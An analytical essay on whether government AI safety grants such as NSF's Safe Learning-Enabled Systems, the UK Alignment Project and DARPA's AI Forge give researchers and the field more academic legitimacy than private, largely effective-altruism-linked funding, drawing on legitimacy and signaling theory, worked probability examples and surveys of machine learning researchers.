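# Legitimacy and academic signaling effects of government AI safety grants

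## Who funds AI safety research, and what legitimacy and signaling mean

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Some of this work deals with failures familiar from older engineering disciplines, such as a self-driving car misreading an unusual road or a medical model reporting high confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Other work deals with highly capable systems that might deceive or evade the people who run them. The main technical areas are interpretability (finding out what happens inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system dependable under unfamiliar or hostile conditions), alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended) and control (limiting the harm a system can do if alignment fails).

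Private donors, many of them from a single social movement, effective altruism, paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Dedicated government programs came later. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research outside medicine through peer-reviewed grants, opened its program in 2023. Public and private grants can fund the same experiments but may affect a researcher's standing differently. A young professor who takes up a new subject depends on colleagues, tenure committees and other funders, who may view a grant from a national science agency differently from one from a private foundation. Whether they do, and whether the difference helps make AI safety a respectable academic subject, is disputed. Few studies have tested this directly in AI safety, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

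### Effective altruism and the private funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good with the resources they have. They compare causes by how much an extra dollar or year of work would achieve. By that reasoning, work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI was a strong candidate for donations even if the chance of catastrophe was small, because the possible harm was so large and few other donors were funding it.

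Here, an EA-linked funder is one whose money, staff or priorities come largely from the effective altruism (EA) movement. The main one is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. It has spent tens of millions of dollars a year on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also makes medium and large grants. The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller ones, often to individuals who want to retrain or work independently, and has received part of its budget from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund made grants briefly in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

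Only some private funding for AI safety comes from EA donors. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also funds AI safety research, as do AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This matters when comparing private grants with government grants. Academics who discount a grant because of its association with EA might not discount all private grants, but they would if their reason was that no public agency had reviewed the work.

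### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set deadlines of May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024. The agency planned to award $20 million, split evenly between two fiscal years, subject to the availability of funds. Applicants could request up to $800,000 over up to three years, or up to $1.5 million over up to four years if they also planned experiments on a working system. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year.

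The call covered any system with a machine learning component, including systems in medicine, finance and transport. NSF wanted researchers to prevent failures such as systems reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. The agency ruled out projects that would make a system safer only as a by-product of making it more accurate, as well as work on securing systems against adversaries.

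NSF selected SLES proposals through its ordinary procedure. A program officer and, usually, three to ten outside experts review each proposal, and senior NSF staff then review the recommendations. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but NSF alone made the decisions, and employees of the two donors could not take part in any proposal. NSF required award holders to acknowledge partner support in their publications, and its model wording names both donors after NSF. Because a paper from the program can credit public and private funders in the same sentence, SLES is an awkward test case for comparing the two kinds of funding.

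Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The documented private share is therefore a quarter of the planned $20 million. NSF's call does not divide the total among the three partners. Good Ventures has usually funded the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the $5 million may well be the contribution of both.

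After the first deadline, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more money and projects than planned, on subjects from power grids to generative AI. If NSF kept to its budget, about $9.1 million remained for proposals from the January 2024 deadline, but the amount it actually awarded in that round, and therefore the total, is uncertain. NSF has since archived the call. Because the awards could last three or four years, some first-round projects may run into 2027, and their effect on careers will take longer to appear.

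### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025. The fund focuses on alignment, a narrower subject than that of SLES, but is open to researchers in fields as far from computer science as cognitive science. It began with more than £15 million, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organization. Canada's AI safety institute contributed up to $1 million through CIFAR, and Amazon Web Services added up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

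The fund had grown by the time the government announced the first grants on February 20, 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put the total at over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries in its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller private funds and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. Coefficient Giving is not listed. The release gives no sums for the other backers, so the public share of the £27 million is unclear. Alignment Project grants are government grants in the sense that a government institute runs the fund and puts its name to the awards.

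The Alignment Project selects proposals differently from NSF. Under the timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), applicants sent an expression of interest by September 10, 2025 and learned a week later whether they had been shortlisted. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to revise and complete a full application with help from a "research sponsor". The advisory board includes prominent computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as well as Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Outsiders can infer from an NSF award that a panel of academic peers approved the proposal, and from an Alignment Project award that a government institute with its own alignment team approved it after helping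 to shape it. The institute's staff probably know the subject better than most NSF panels would, but a sceptical department may give more weight to reviewers with no stake in it.

According to the February release, a second round of the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* was due in summer 2026, but it had not opened by mid-August. On the program's website, the institute listed applications as closed and wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It said first-round awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

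### AI Forge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) presents the newest of the three programs, AI Forge, as defense research. It announced the program with NSF on June 1, 2026, and both agencies work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency. The announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), lists three areas of work: interpretability, control, and adversarial robustness, meaning a system's ability to withstand deliberate attack. Adversarial robustness is close to the work on adversaries that NSF had excluded from SLES three years earlier. DARPA drew up 15 research challenges with AI companies and with officials from military and intelligence agencies, and it plans to revise them every six months. In the accompanying report, DARPA (2026) justified public funding by arguing that private industry underfunds these problems because they lack an immediate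 commercial payoff.

DARPA began with a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), that asked universities to describe their capabilities. Each institution could submit one response, which required approval from a senior administrator such as the provost. DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses. The total budget is less certain because a US defense department release, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge without saying how many years it covers.

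A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the competition. *About AI Forge*, the public site of GovSignals, which operates the program's online platform, describes the steps. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, with an endorsement letter signed by its administration. A Governing Council chooses some teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then picks the winners, who have 12 months to produce results and demonstrate them to the council. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. The budget cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including overhead.

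As of late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects for AI Forge, and DARPA's program page mentioned no awards, so there is no evidence yet of how the program's grants affect their recipients. Its rules may still have had some effect. Each institution can submit only one proposal, so it has to choose which of its researchers to back. That choice has required someone in a provost's or vice president's office to think about interpretability and control, perhaps for the first time.

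### Legitimacy

Legitimacy here means that peers, departments and other funders accept a topic as a proper subject of research. The usual starting point is the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 article *Managing Legitimacy*, which defines legitimacy as a general belief within a society that an organization's actions are desirable or proper by that society's norms. Extending his account from organizations to research topics is fairly natural, since topics also depend on the approval of people who rarely examine them closely.

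Suchman separated three grounds for accepting an activity. The first is pragmatic, meaning that the activity serves the audience's interests. A computer science department might hire in AI safety because the new professor will bring in grants and attract students, whatever the senior faculty think of the subject. Acceptance is moral when the audience judges that the activity is right or that its methods are proper. Colleagues who believe that AI safety addresses a real danger, and who see its papers pass demanding review, accept it on this ground. The deepest kind of acceptance is cognitive, in which people take the activity for granted and no longer ask for a justification. A professor who works on databases, for example, does not have to explain why databases belong in a computer science department.

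A grant program can plausibly affect all three kinds of acceptance, but at different speeds. Money from either a government or a private foundation buys practical acceptance quickly, though that acceptance may end when the money does. Peer review by a national agency matters more for moral acceptance, because many academics regard it as the proper way to decide what deserves support. Taken-for-granted acceptance probably needs years of courses, students, conference sessions and repeated funding calls. A program that closes after two deadlines, as SLES did, seems unlikely to produce it alone.

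### Signals

A signal is an observable fact, such as a grant, from which others infer a quality they cannot check directly. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they look at education. Spence showed that education can sort applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful, provided weaker applicants need more effort or money to get it. If everyone needed the same effort and money, weak applicants would get as much education as strong ones, and employers would learn nothing from it.

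Grants fit the theory with one adjustment. Students can choose to buy more education, whereas researchers can only apply for a grant and wait for a decision. The difficulty lies mostly in the odds of winning. Suppose that preparing a proposal costs *k*, that a grant is worth *b* to its holder, and that strong and weak applicants win with probabilities *p* and *q*. Only strong researchers will find it worth applying if

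*q* × *b* < *k* < *p* × *b*.

In practice weak researchers also apply, so an observer has to judge applicants by whether they win. A grant multiplies the odds that its holder is strong by *p*/*q*, the success rate of strong applicants divided by that of weak ones. In a hypothetical pool where a quarter of the applicants are strong, the odds start at 1 to 3. If strong applicants win 30 percent of the time and weak ones 5 percent, the ratio is 6, and the odds that a winner is strong rise to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. If weak applicants instead win 25 percent of the time, the probability rises only from 25 to about 29 percent.

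Scarcity alone does not make a grant informative. Winning a one-in-a-thousand lottery, for example, is no evidence of merit. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, publicized its SLES award by noting that the money went to "only 11 projects". On Spence's reasoning, readers would also need to know how well NSF's panels told good proposals from bad ones, though the number alone would impress many of them.

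The condition also doesn't depend on who the funder is. A private foundation with careful reviewers could produce a stronger signal than a government agency with careless ones, and institutions advertise private grants in much the same way. In *Coefficient Giving*, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute, said it was "proud to announce" a $1 million grant to its AI safety researcher Maksym Andriushchenko. The claim that a government grant is the better signal requires a further premise, either that government panels are better at telling strong applicants from weak ones, or that people who read CVs know and trust those panels more, even if the panels are no better. The second premise is about reputation and could be true in only some countries or disciplines.

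### Payment, and the certification of people and topics

A grant can pay for work, certify a person and certify a topic. Certifying means giving outsiders a reason to think well of a person or topic they have not examined themselves.

Public and private grants are close substitutes as sources of money. Andriushchenko's $1 million is within the range of SLES awards, and it would pay for similar numbers of students and similar amounts of computing from either funder. The terms can differ, especially the allowance for indirect costs (university expenses, such as buildings and administration, that a grant helps cover but that aren't tied to a single project). If money were all that mattered, the choice between government and philanthropic funding would depend only on amounts and terms.

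Most of the dispute is about certification. A laboratory advertises a competitive award to improve readers' opinion of the researchers who won it, while statements about the program as a whole are meant to improve their opinion of the subject. In NSF's announcement of the first SLES awards, for example, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that the agency's commitment to studying AI safety "sends a clear message to the AI research community".

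Either effect can occur without the other. An engineer might win a SLES award for work on power grids, and her department might give her full credit for an NSF grant without anyone forming an opinion of AI safety. A program might also make the subject seem a safer choice to a graduate student who never applies. What a grant endorses also depends on its label. British officials used the word "alignment" in their fund's name, NSF chose "safe learning-enabled systems", and DARPA describes much the same kind of research as a contribution to national security. If a professor wins money from AI Forge, her colleagues may come to regard national security work on AI as respectable without changing their view of AI safety.

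Spence's condition also applies to topics, since a government program is good evidence of a subject's merit only if it is hard to get one for a weak subject. SLES may be weaker evidence because Open Philanthropy offered NSF $5 million toward a subject that Open Philanthropy already favored, and an agency may set a lower bar for a program when someone else pays part of the cost. According to the documented figures, though, NSF still planned to commit about $15 million of its own, which would be a lot to spend if its staff saw little merit in the subject.

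These distinctions also affect what would count as evidence. If government grants certify people, winners should go on to receive more grants, promotions and job offers than applicants of similar quality who narrowly missed out. If the grants certify a topic, more researchers who never held one should enter the field, and their departments should object less.

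## The case that a government grant gives a credential private money cannot

### The 2022 campaign

A year before NSF announced SLES, a small group of supporters tried to persuade the agency to adopt AI safety as a topic. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for the 2023 round of its Convergence Accelerator, which funds research on a few topics each round. Murphy (2022), in *Action*, asked readers to help coordinate the replies, due by February 28. Murphy quoted an email that Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an NSF-funded researcher, had sent to an AI safety mailing list run by the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

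Dori-Hacohen expected most of the benefit to come from outside the funded projects. A call for proposals would lead more researchers to learn about AI safety, and some of them might move their work toward it. She thought this effect would outlast the results of any research the call funded. She cited disinformation as a precedent, because a large group of researchers had coordinated their replies to a similar NSF request a couple of years earlier. She credited them with getting disinformation chosen as one of two topics for 2021, which brought $9 million in federal funding, some of it for her own work, and many later opportunities for the grantees. She benefited from that decision, however, and NSF may have had other reasons to choose a subject that was already well known.

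She also argued that the campaign could do some good even if NSF chose another topic. The agency's program managers would read the replies, and if a few of them came to see AI safety as important, that could help "the acceptance of this subfield" later. Her attention to program managers makes sense because agency staff decide whether to issue a call for proposals, while review panels rank the proposals that arrive. Opening a program does more to certify the topic than the panel's choices do, since those mainly certify people and projects.

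One commenter on the campaign expected the change in the field's status with government and academics to matter more than the extra money, because an NSF grant works as a credential of sorts for a legitimate line of inquiry. The commenter also thought policy work would benefit if people outside the AI safety community found the research credible. Larks, another commenter, feared that NSF money would dilute the field but still agreed that it "could help significantly raise the prestige of the field". Larks's comment is stronger evidence because it came from an opponent, though both commenters were making predictions.

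The state of private funding in early 2022 helps explain the interest in prestige. According to Larks, at least four major groups had EA money for AI safety and were struggling to find enough good applicants. The Convergence Accelerator program had only about $12.5 million. If private money was that plentiful, a few million public dollars would have paid for little work that good researchers couldn't already get funded. Money was still part of the appeal. Murphy warned that the surplus might not last until 2023, and the FTX Future Fund collapsed later in 2022.

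Murphy also pointed out that a 2019 federal strategy for AI research already discussed long-term safety and value alignment. These topics therefore had official approval on paper before the campaign, but a funding program would have given researchers something to apply for and put on a CV.

The launch of SLES shows in some detail what kind of credential the supporters were hoping for. It isn't evidence that their campaign worked, because SLES came from NSF's computing directorate, not the Convergence Accelerator.

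### Why an award might persuade a skeptic

A senior computer science professor voting on a younger colleague's promotion may know little about AI safety and suspect that much of it is speculation. He is unlikely to read the colleague's papers closely, so the case for government grants depends on what he can reasonably infer from the award itself.

An observer can infer more from a grant if the winner had competitors. NSF opened SLES to any accredited US college or university, including community colleges, and to nonprofit research organizations. It set no limit on proposals per institution but limited each researcher to one proposal per deadline. A private funder can run an open competition too. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 research areas and gave advice to applicants new to the field.

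A government agency's name may also add little credibility to a grant awarded without competition. Sumability's *Lawmakers Scrutinize NIST Over AI Safety Research Grants and Standards*, a brief second-hand summary, reports that members of the House Science Committee criticized the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a lack of transparency about its AI safety grants, including a planned partnership with the research organization RAND. They wanted NIST to award such grants competitively and hold them to the scientific standards of other federal research. They also complained that AI safety work by outside groups often lacked evidence and peer review. If the summary is accurate, these lawmakers cared about the procedure behind the grants and were not reassured by NIST's name.

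A specialist donor would find it harder to match review by people outside the AI safety community. For SLES, NSF's program officers chose reviewers with expertise in each proposal's fields and checked for conflicts of interest. To help with those checks, applicants had to list everyone involved, including unpaid collaborators and advisory committee members. Reviewers judged each proposal on its intellectual merit and its benefit to society, and strength on one could not make up for weakness on the other. Applicants had to explain in plain language what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and describe how they would test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section.

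A specialist in control theory or software verification can judge such a plan without an opinion on AI catastrophe. The specialist's approval helps persuade the skeptical professor, who may think AI safety researchers approve one another's work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research areas in its call were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Such evaluators may choose better projects than a general panel would, but their approval is less persuasive to someone who doubts the subject, because he also doubts its experts.

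Reviewers could approve a SLES proposal without having an opinion about catastrophic risk, so an award does not mean they endorsed one. Going by NSF's summaries, only two of the 11 first-round projects, one led from Harvard and one from UCLA, are clearly about generative AI. Most of the others deal with robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for safe learning.

NSF also leaves a public record of its decisions. The grant search site GrantEngine reproduces the abstract of an award for testing safety methods on small autonomous vehicles. The abstract mentions the partnership with Open Philanthropy and ends with a statement that NSF found the project "worthy of support" under its two review criteria. When a SLES grant ends, the researchers must also write a summary for the general public, which NSF posts exactly as submitted. Private foundations publish their grants too, but sometimes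 in little detail. Open Philanthropy described its $5 million grant to NSF in two sentences that give the amount, recipient, purpose and focus area but don't mention a review.

The last part of the argument is that NSF has little stake in the conclusion. It supports nearly every academic science outside medicine, and the $10 million a year it planned for SLES was about 0.1% of the $8.5 billion annual spending that Larks cited. Its reputation would hardly suffer if advanced AI turned out to be harmless. Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a focus area before it received any particular proposal, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell the kind of system that alignment researchers study. The professor might suspect any of them of paying for conclusions they like. He could be wrong, since a donor who takes the risk seriously has good reason to reject weak work, but he has no easy way to check.

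This argument fits NSF better than it fits governments in general. The British government set up its AI Security Institute to deal with serious risks from AI, and DARPA funds research for military purposes. A skeptic could say that both funders had decided the subject was important before they asked for proposals.

Universities treat a connection with a government program as worth advertising, even when no grant is involved. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) announced that one of the university's computer scientists had joined the Alignment Project's board, and repeated the British institute's description of the board as "world-class". But the board also includes Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, two of the most honored computer scientists alive, and their names may have impressed the university more than the government's involvement did.

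### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the professor's beliefs about a funder might matter. Suppose he gives a project a 30 percent chance of being sound before he hears who funded it, so he would expect 300 of 1,000 such projects to be sound and 700 unsound. The table gives his estimate after an award under three beliefs about the funder.

| What the professor believes about the funder | Sound projects funded | Unsound projects funded | Chance that a funded project is sound |
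|---|---|---|---|
| Public panel: funds 25% of sound and 5% of unsound projects | 75 | 35 | 68% |
| Private funder: funds 50% of sound and 40% of unsound projects | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| Private funder: funds 50% of sound and 10% of unsound projects | 150 | 70 | 68% |

The public award more than doubles his confidence, while the private award barely changes it if he thinks the donor funds almost anything in the field. The gap disappears if he thinks the donor is five times as likely to fund a sound project as an unsound one, the same ratio he assumes for the public panel. The donor in the last row funds twice as many sound projects as the panel does, but this doesn't lower his confidence in its grantees, because his estimate depends only on the ratio.

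The percentages in the first column are beliefs and may be false. A private funder might reject 90 percent of unsound projects while the professor assumes that it rejects only 60 percent. Its grantees would then get less credit than they deserve. The funder could try to correct him by publishing its criteria, its rejection rate and the names of its reviewers. NSF has less need to do this, because many American professors have applied to it, received its reviews and served on its panels. On this account, "cannot" in the supporters' claim is too strong, because a private donor's disadvantage is that professors know it less well, which it could overcome with time and openness.

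The effect of an award also depends on how likely the professor already thinks the project is to be sound. Suppose he will support his colleague only if he puts that chance above 50 percent. Under the first two beliefs in the table, a public award will persuade him if his estimate starts above about 17 percent, but a private award will do so only if it starts above about 44 percent. The funder's identity therefore decides his vote only if he starts between those figures, doubtful about the project but not almost certain that it is worthless.

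The example favors the public panel by assuming that it funds only 5 percent of unsound projects, which implies that it would leave money unspent if nearly all the proposals were bad. A real panel with a budget for nine awards might choose the nine best proposals even in a weak field. NSF made slightly more first-round SLES awards than planned, which could mean that the proposals were unusually strong or that the bar was low. An outsider who hasn't seen the rejected proposals can't tell which. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether academics adjust their opinions in anything like this way. Experiments on funder names provide more direct evidence on that question.

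### Private money under a public name

Several private donors have paid into government programs although they could have funded researchers themselves. One possible reason is that they value the credential and think a public agency is better able to give it. Their stated reasons only partly support this explanation.

Open Philanthropy gave up a good deal of control when it supported SLES. NSF made the award decisions and aimed to answer applicants within six months, which is slow by the standards of the EA funders that Larks described. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy said only that the money would support research into ways of guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems, and did not mention academic standing.

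It may have wanted information. NSF let the donors see proposals and anonymous reviews, and agreed to share the grantees' annual and final reports with them. A foundation looking for university researchers able to do safety work could learn a lot from these documents, including proposals from applicants who would never have approached it directly.

It may also have wanted to draw in federal money. Suppose Open Philanthropy thought that a dollar awarded by an NSF panel did *v* times as much good as a dollar it granted itself. If its $5 million brought in $15 million that NSF would otherwise have spent on other subjects, contributing was the better choice whenever

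20 × *v* > 5,

or whenever *v* was above one quarter. On those terms the foundation could have thought NSF's choices much worse than its own, placed no value on the agency's name, and still paid. Some of the program's supporters did describe Open Philanthropy's money as essential to creating it. If NSF would have spent the $15 million on AI safety anyway, *v* would have to be above 1, and the name or the access to applicants becomes a more likely motive.

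OpenAI, a donor to the Alignment Project, explained its reasons more fully in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its $7.5 million contribution. It wrote that the UK AI Security Institute already had a working grant process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, so the new money could go straight to more projects. An efficient private foundation could have offered the same practical advantages. OpenAI also mentioned the institute's coalition of backers, its experience in running research funding and its government mandate to work on serious AI risks. A private foundation could have all of these except the mandate.

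OpenAI stressed that its contribution would not influence the selection process, and it repeatedly described the research as independent. A company that pays for research on the dangers of its own products has an obvious reason to let someone else choose the researchers. The skeptical professor would probably be more suspicious of a grant directly from OpenAI. Of all the donors' explanations, OpenAI's comes closest to supporting the credential argument, although the reputational motive is an inference, because OpenAI did not say that it wanted the government's name on the grants.

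Schmidt Sciences had less need of a government fund to reach academics, so access to respected researchers is a weak explanation for why it joined the Alignment Project. When it announced that it was joining (Schmidt Sciences, 2025), its own AI safety program had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects. It had also funded Zico Kolter and supported Bengio's safety research, and both sit on the Alignment Project's advisory board. In the announcement, Schmidt Sciences emphasized an international coalition that would combine grants with computing and venture capital, which suggests that the scale of the effort attracted it. It presented the new fund as building on its own program, so it evidently did not regard direct grants as a poor substitute for public ones.

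Under the Alignment Project's rules, the government's name on a grant is also a less reliable sign of who chose the winners. A panel assessed the full applications independently of the research sponsors who had helped write them. But the UK AI Security Institute also let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. It is unclear how many funders did so, and OpenAI, which joined late, said it did not intervene in the process. A professor who reads "UK AI Security Institute" on a CV might still assume that only public officials and independent experts chose the winners. That assumption would have been safer under the SLES rules, because NSF limited its private partners to observing.

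NSF printed both SLES donors' logos on the call, and grantees had to credit the donors in their papers. This was an odd arrangement if the donors mainly wanted to put a public agency's name in front of their own. The acknowledgment rule may simply reflect NSF's disclosure standards. But donors who thought their names would hurt young researchers would have had a reason to ask for less publicity, and no such request appears in the program's published terms.

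## The case that AI safety gained its academic standing without government grants

One can doubt that AI safety needed NSF awards, even if an award would impress a skeptical professor. On this view, private donors, AI companies and a few famous researchers had already made the subject respectable, and governments began paying for it after opinion had shifted. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the field's donors and institutions, puts the turning point in 2015, eight years before SLES.

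In 2009, before AI safety gained academic standing, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society in the field, considered whether people might lose control of AI systems. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's report, which described "overall skepticism" about any large-scale loss of control.

### Private grants to established academics

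In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research in response to this agreement. So some opinion had shifted before even the private money arrived, although signing the letter required little of the signatories and did not commit them to a view about catastrophe.

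The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The winners included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Six years after the AAAI panel's report, Dietterich was taking private money to study how a learning system could act cautiously in situations its designers had not foreseen. NSF asked for similar work in 2023. Rossi said the program "fills a gap" in international funding, which suggests that public agencies were offering little for such research.

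Universities willingly publicized their private funding. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant to institutes at the two universities and named both Musk and Open Philanthropy as the source.

Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to the round. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. The results were mixed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages, and the winning projects included little deep learning, the approach behind most of the recent progress in AI. Open Philanthropy suspected that long applications for modest sums had put people off, but it had no chance to ask them. It also disclosed that several of its staff had friends or former colleagues among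 the applicants, which would have given some support to professors who already thought that AI safety researchers approved one another's work.

A larger grant went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes an award of $5,555,550 over five years to start a research center. The foundation hoped a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It estimated only a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good.

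Russell had also applied to NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy expected no decision until at least several months after the January 2017 deadline and chose not to wait. Russell would not have planned to announce the center without substantial new money, so in this case a private donor created an academic institution while the public application was still pending. In January 2021, two years before NSF announced SLES, Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of just under $12 million over five years (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021).

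"Without government grants" is slightly too strong even here, because Russell already had about $280,000 from DARPA. That was under 4 percent of the total of the first Open Philanthropy grant and his existing grants from DARPA, the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity.

The next large grant went to the kind of laboratory that the 2015 round had mostly missed. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio's group and the rest for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. The Montreal institute already had plenty of money, and Bengio received the full $400,000 a year that he said was the most he could add to safety research. The foundation valued the grant partly because many of the best young machine learning researchers passed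 through his laboratory before taking jobs elsewhere, and partly because it wanted examples of safety work that could lead the wider field.

It is hard to tell whether the grant changed Bengio's mind or came after he had already changed it. A commenter in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" of AI safety three years earlier and thought that a Future of Life Institute conference had won him over. If the commenter is right, other researchers persuaded him before MILA got the grant.

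Russell, Dietterich and Bengio had earned their reputations before they took these grants, and AI safety gained standing from them rather than from the donors, who had little of their own. A foundation can repeat this as long as famous professors will accept its money. Its grants do much less for the standing of an assistant professor, because her colleagues cannot rely on her reputation and may judge her by the funder's instead. Supporters of government grants think the credential matters most for researchers like her.

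### Companies, conferences and the warnings of 2023

AI companies also supported the field. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led OpenAI's safety team at different times, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with other researchers in 2016. Campos and Schiff credit OpenAI's experimental research, and this paper in particular, as one of the main reasons AI safety entered mainstream academia. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which became another large employer in the field.

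These jobs made safety a more practical choice for doctoral students and gave departments that care where their graduates find work a reason to tolerate the topic. But universities do not have to hire in an area because companies do. Campos and Schiff also describe companies drawing talent away from universities with extremely high wages, which could leave a department with fewer safety researchers to promote even if it had come to respect them.

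The main machine learning conferences were open to safety research well before governments set up programs for it. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers at the two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Fifteen percent rated themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, which the survey defined as having worked on the topic, and only 3 percent had never heard of it. The survey defined AI safety broadly, so many of the 15 percent may have worked on ordinary reliability, and a yearly count of accepted safety papers would be better evidence than self-ratings. Still, active safety researchers were evidently getting papers into these conferences.

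Public attention came later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the spring of 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, left Google, citing his growing concern about the risks. That May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes it as a call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

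These warnings are the best-known part of the story, but they explain SLES poorly because NSF announced the program in February 2023, before any of them. If NSF was following academic opinion, it was following the slower change that began in 2015. The argument is stronger for the Alignment Project and AI Forge, which the British and American governments announced in 2025 and 2026, when two of the most famous people in the field had been warning about extinction for years.

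### Surveys of machine learning researchers

The claim that opinion changed first rests heavily on the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers between September 16 and October 13, 2019, and 524 of them, or 17 percent, completed at least part of the survey. They described AI safety as work on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", then asked, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" Sixty-eight percent wanted it prioritized more. They report that the figure was 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. Both surveys came before SLES.

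Part of the increase may come from a change in the question. The 2016 survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing risks rather than improving what AI systems can do, and its examples included "long-term existential risks". A researcher who regarded extinction as science fiction could more easily say yes to the 2019 wording. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change in definition may have caused the increase.

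The low response rate adds uncertainty. Sixty-eight percent of the 524 respondents is about 356 people, or 12 percent of everyone invited. The survey team saw no sign of a worrying bias, but found that people who replied tended to have less-cited work than people who didn't. That matters for academic standing, since the most cited researchers often sit on hiring and promotion committees. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the survey, as did a grant from a US defense research program.

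AI Impacts, a research group that has run similar surveys since 2016, questioned 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 70 percent wanted safety research prioritized more, according to DailyAI. Sampling error alone on the 2019 figure is about four percentage points, so the two results are indistinguishable. The release of ChatGPT, the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and NSF's announcement of SLES all came between the two surveys.

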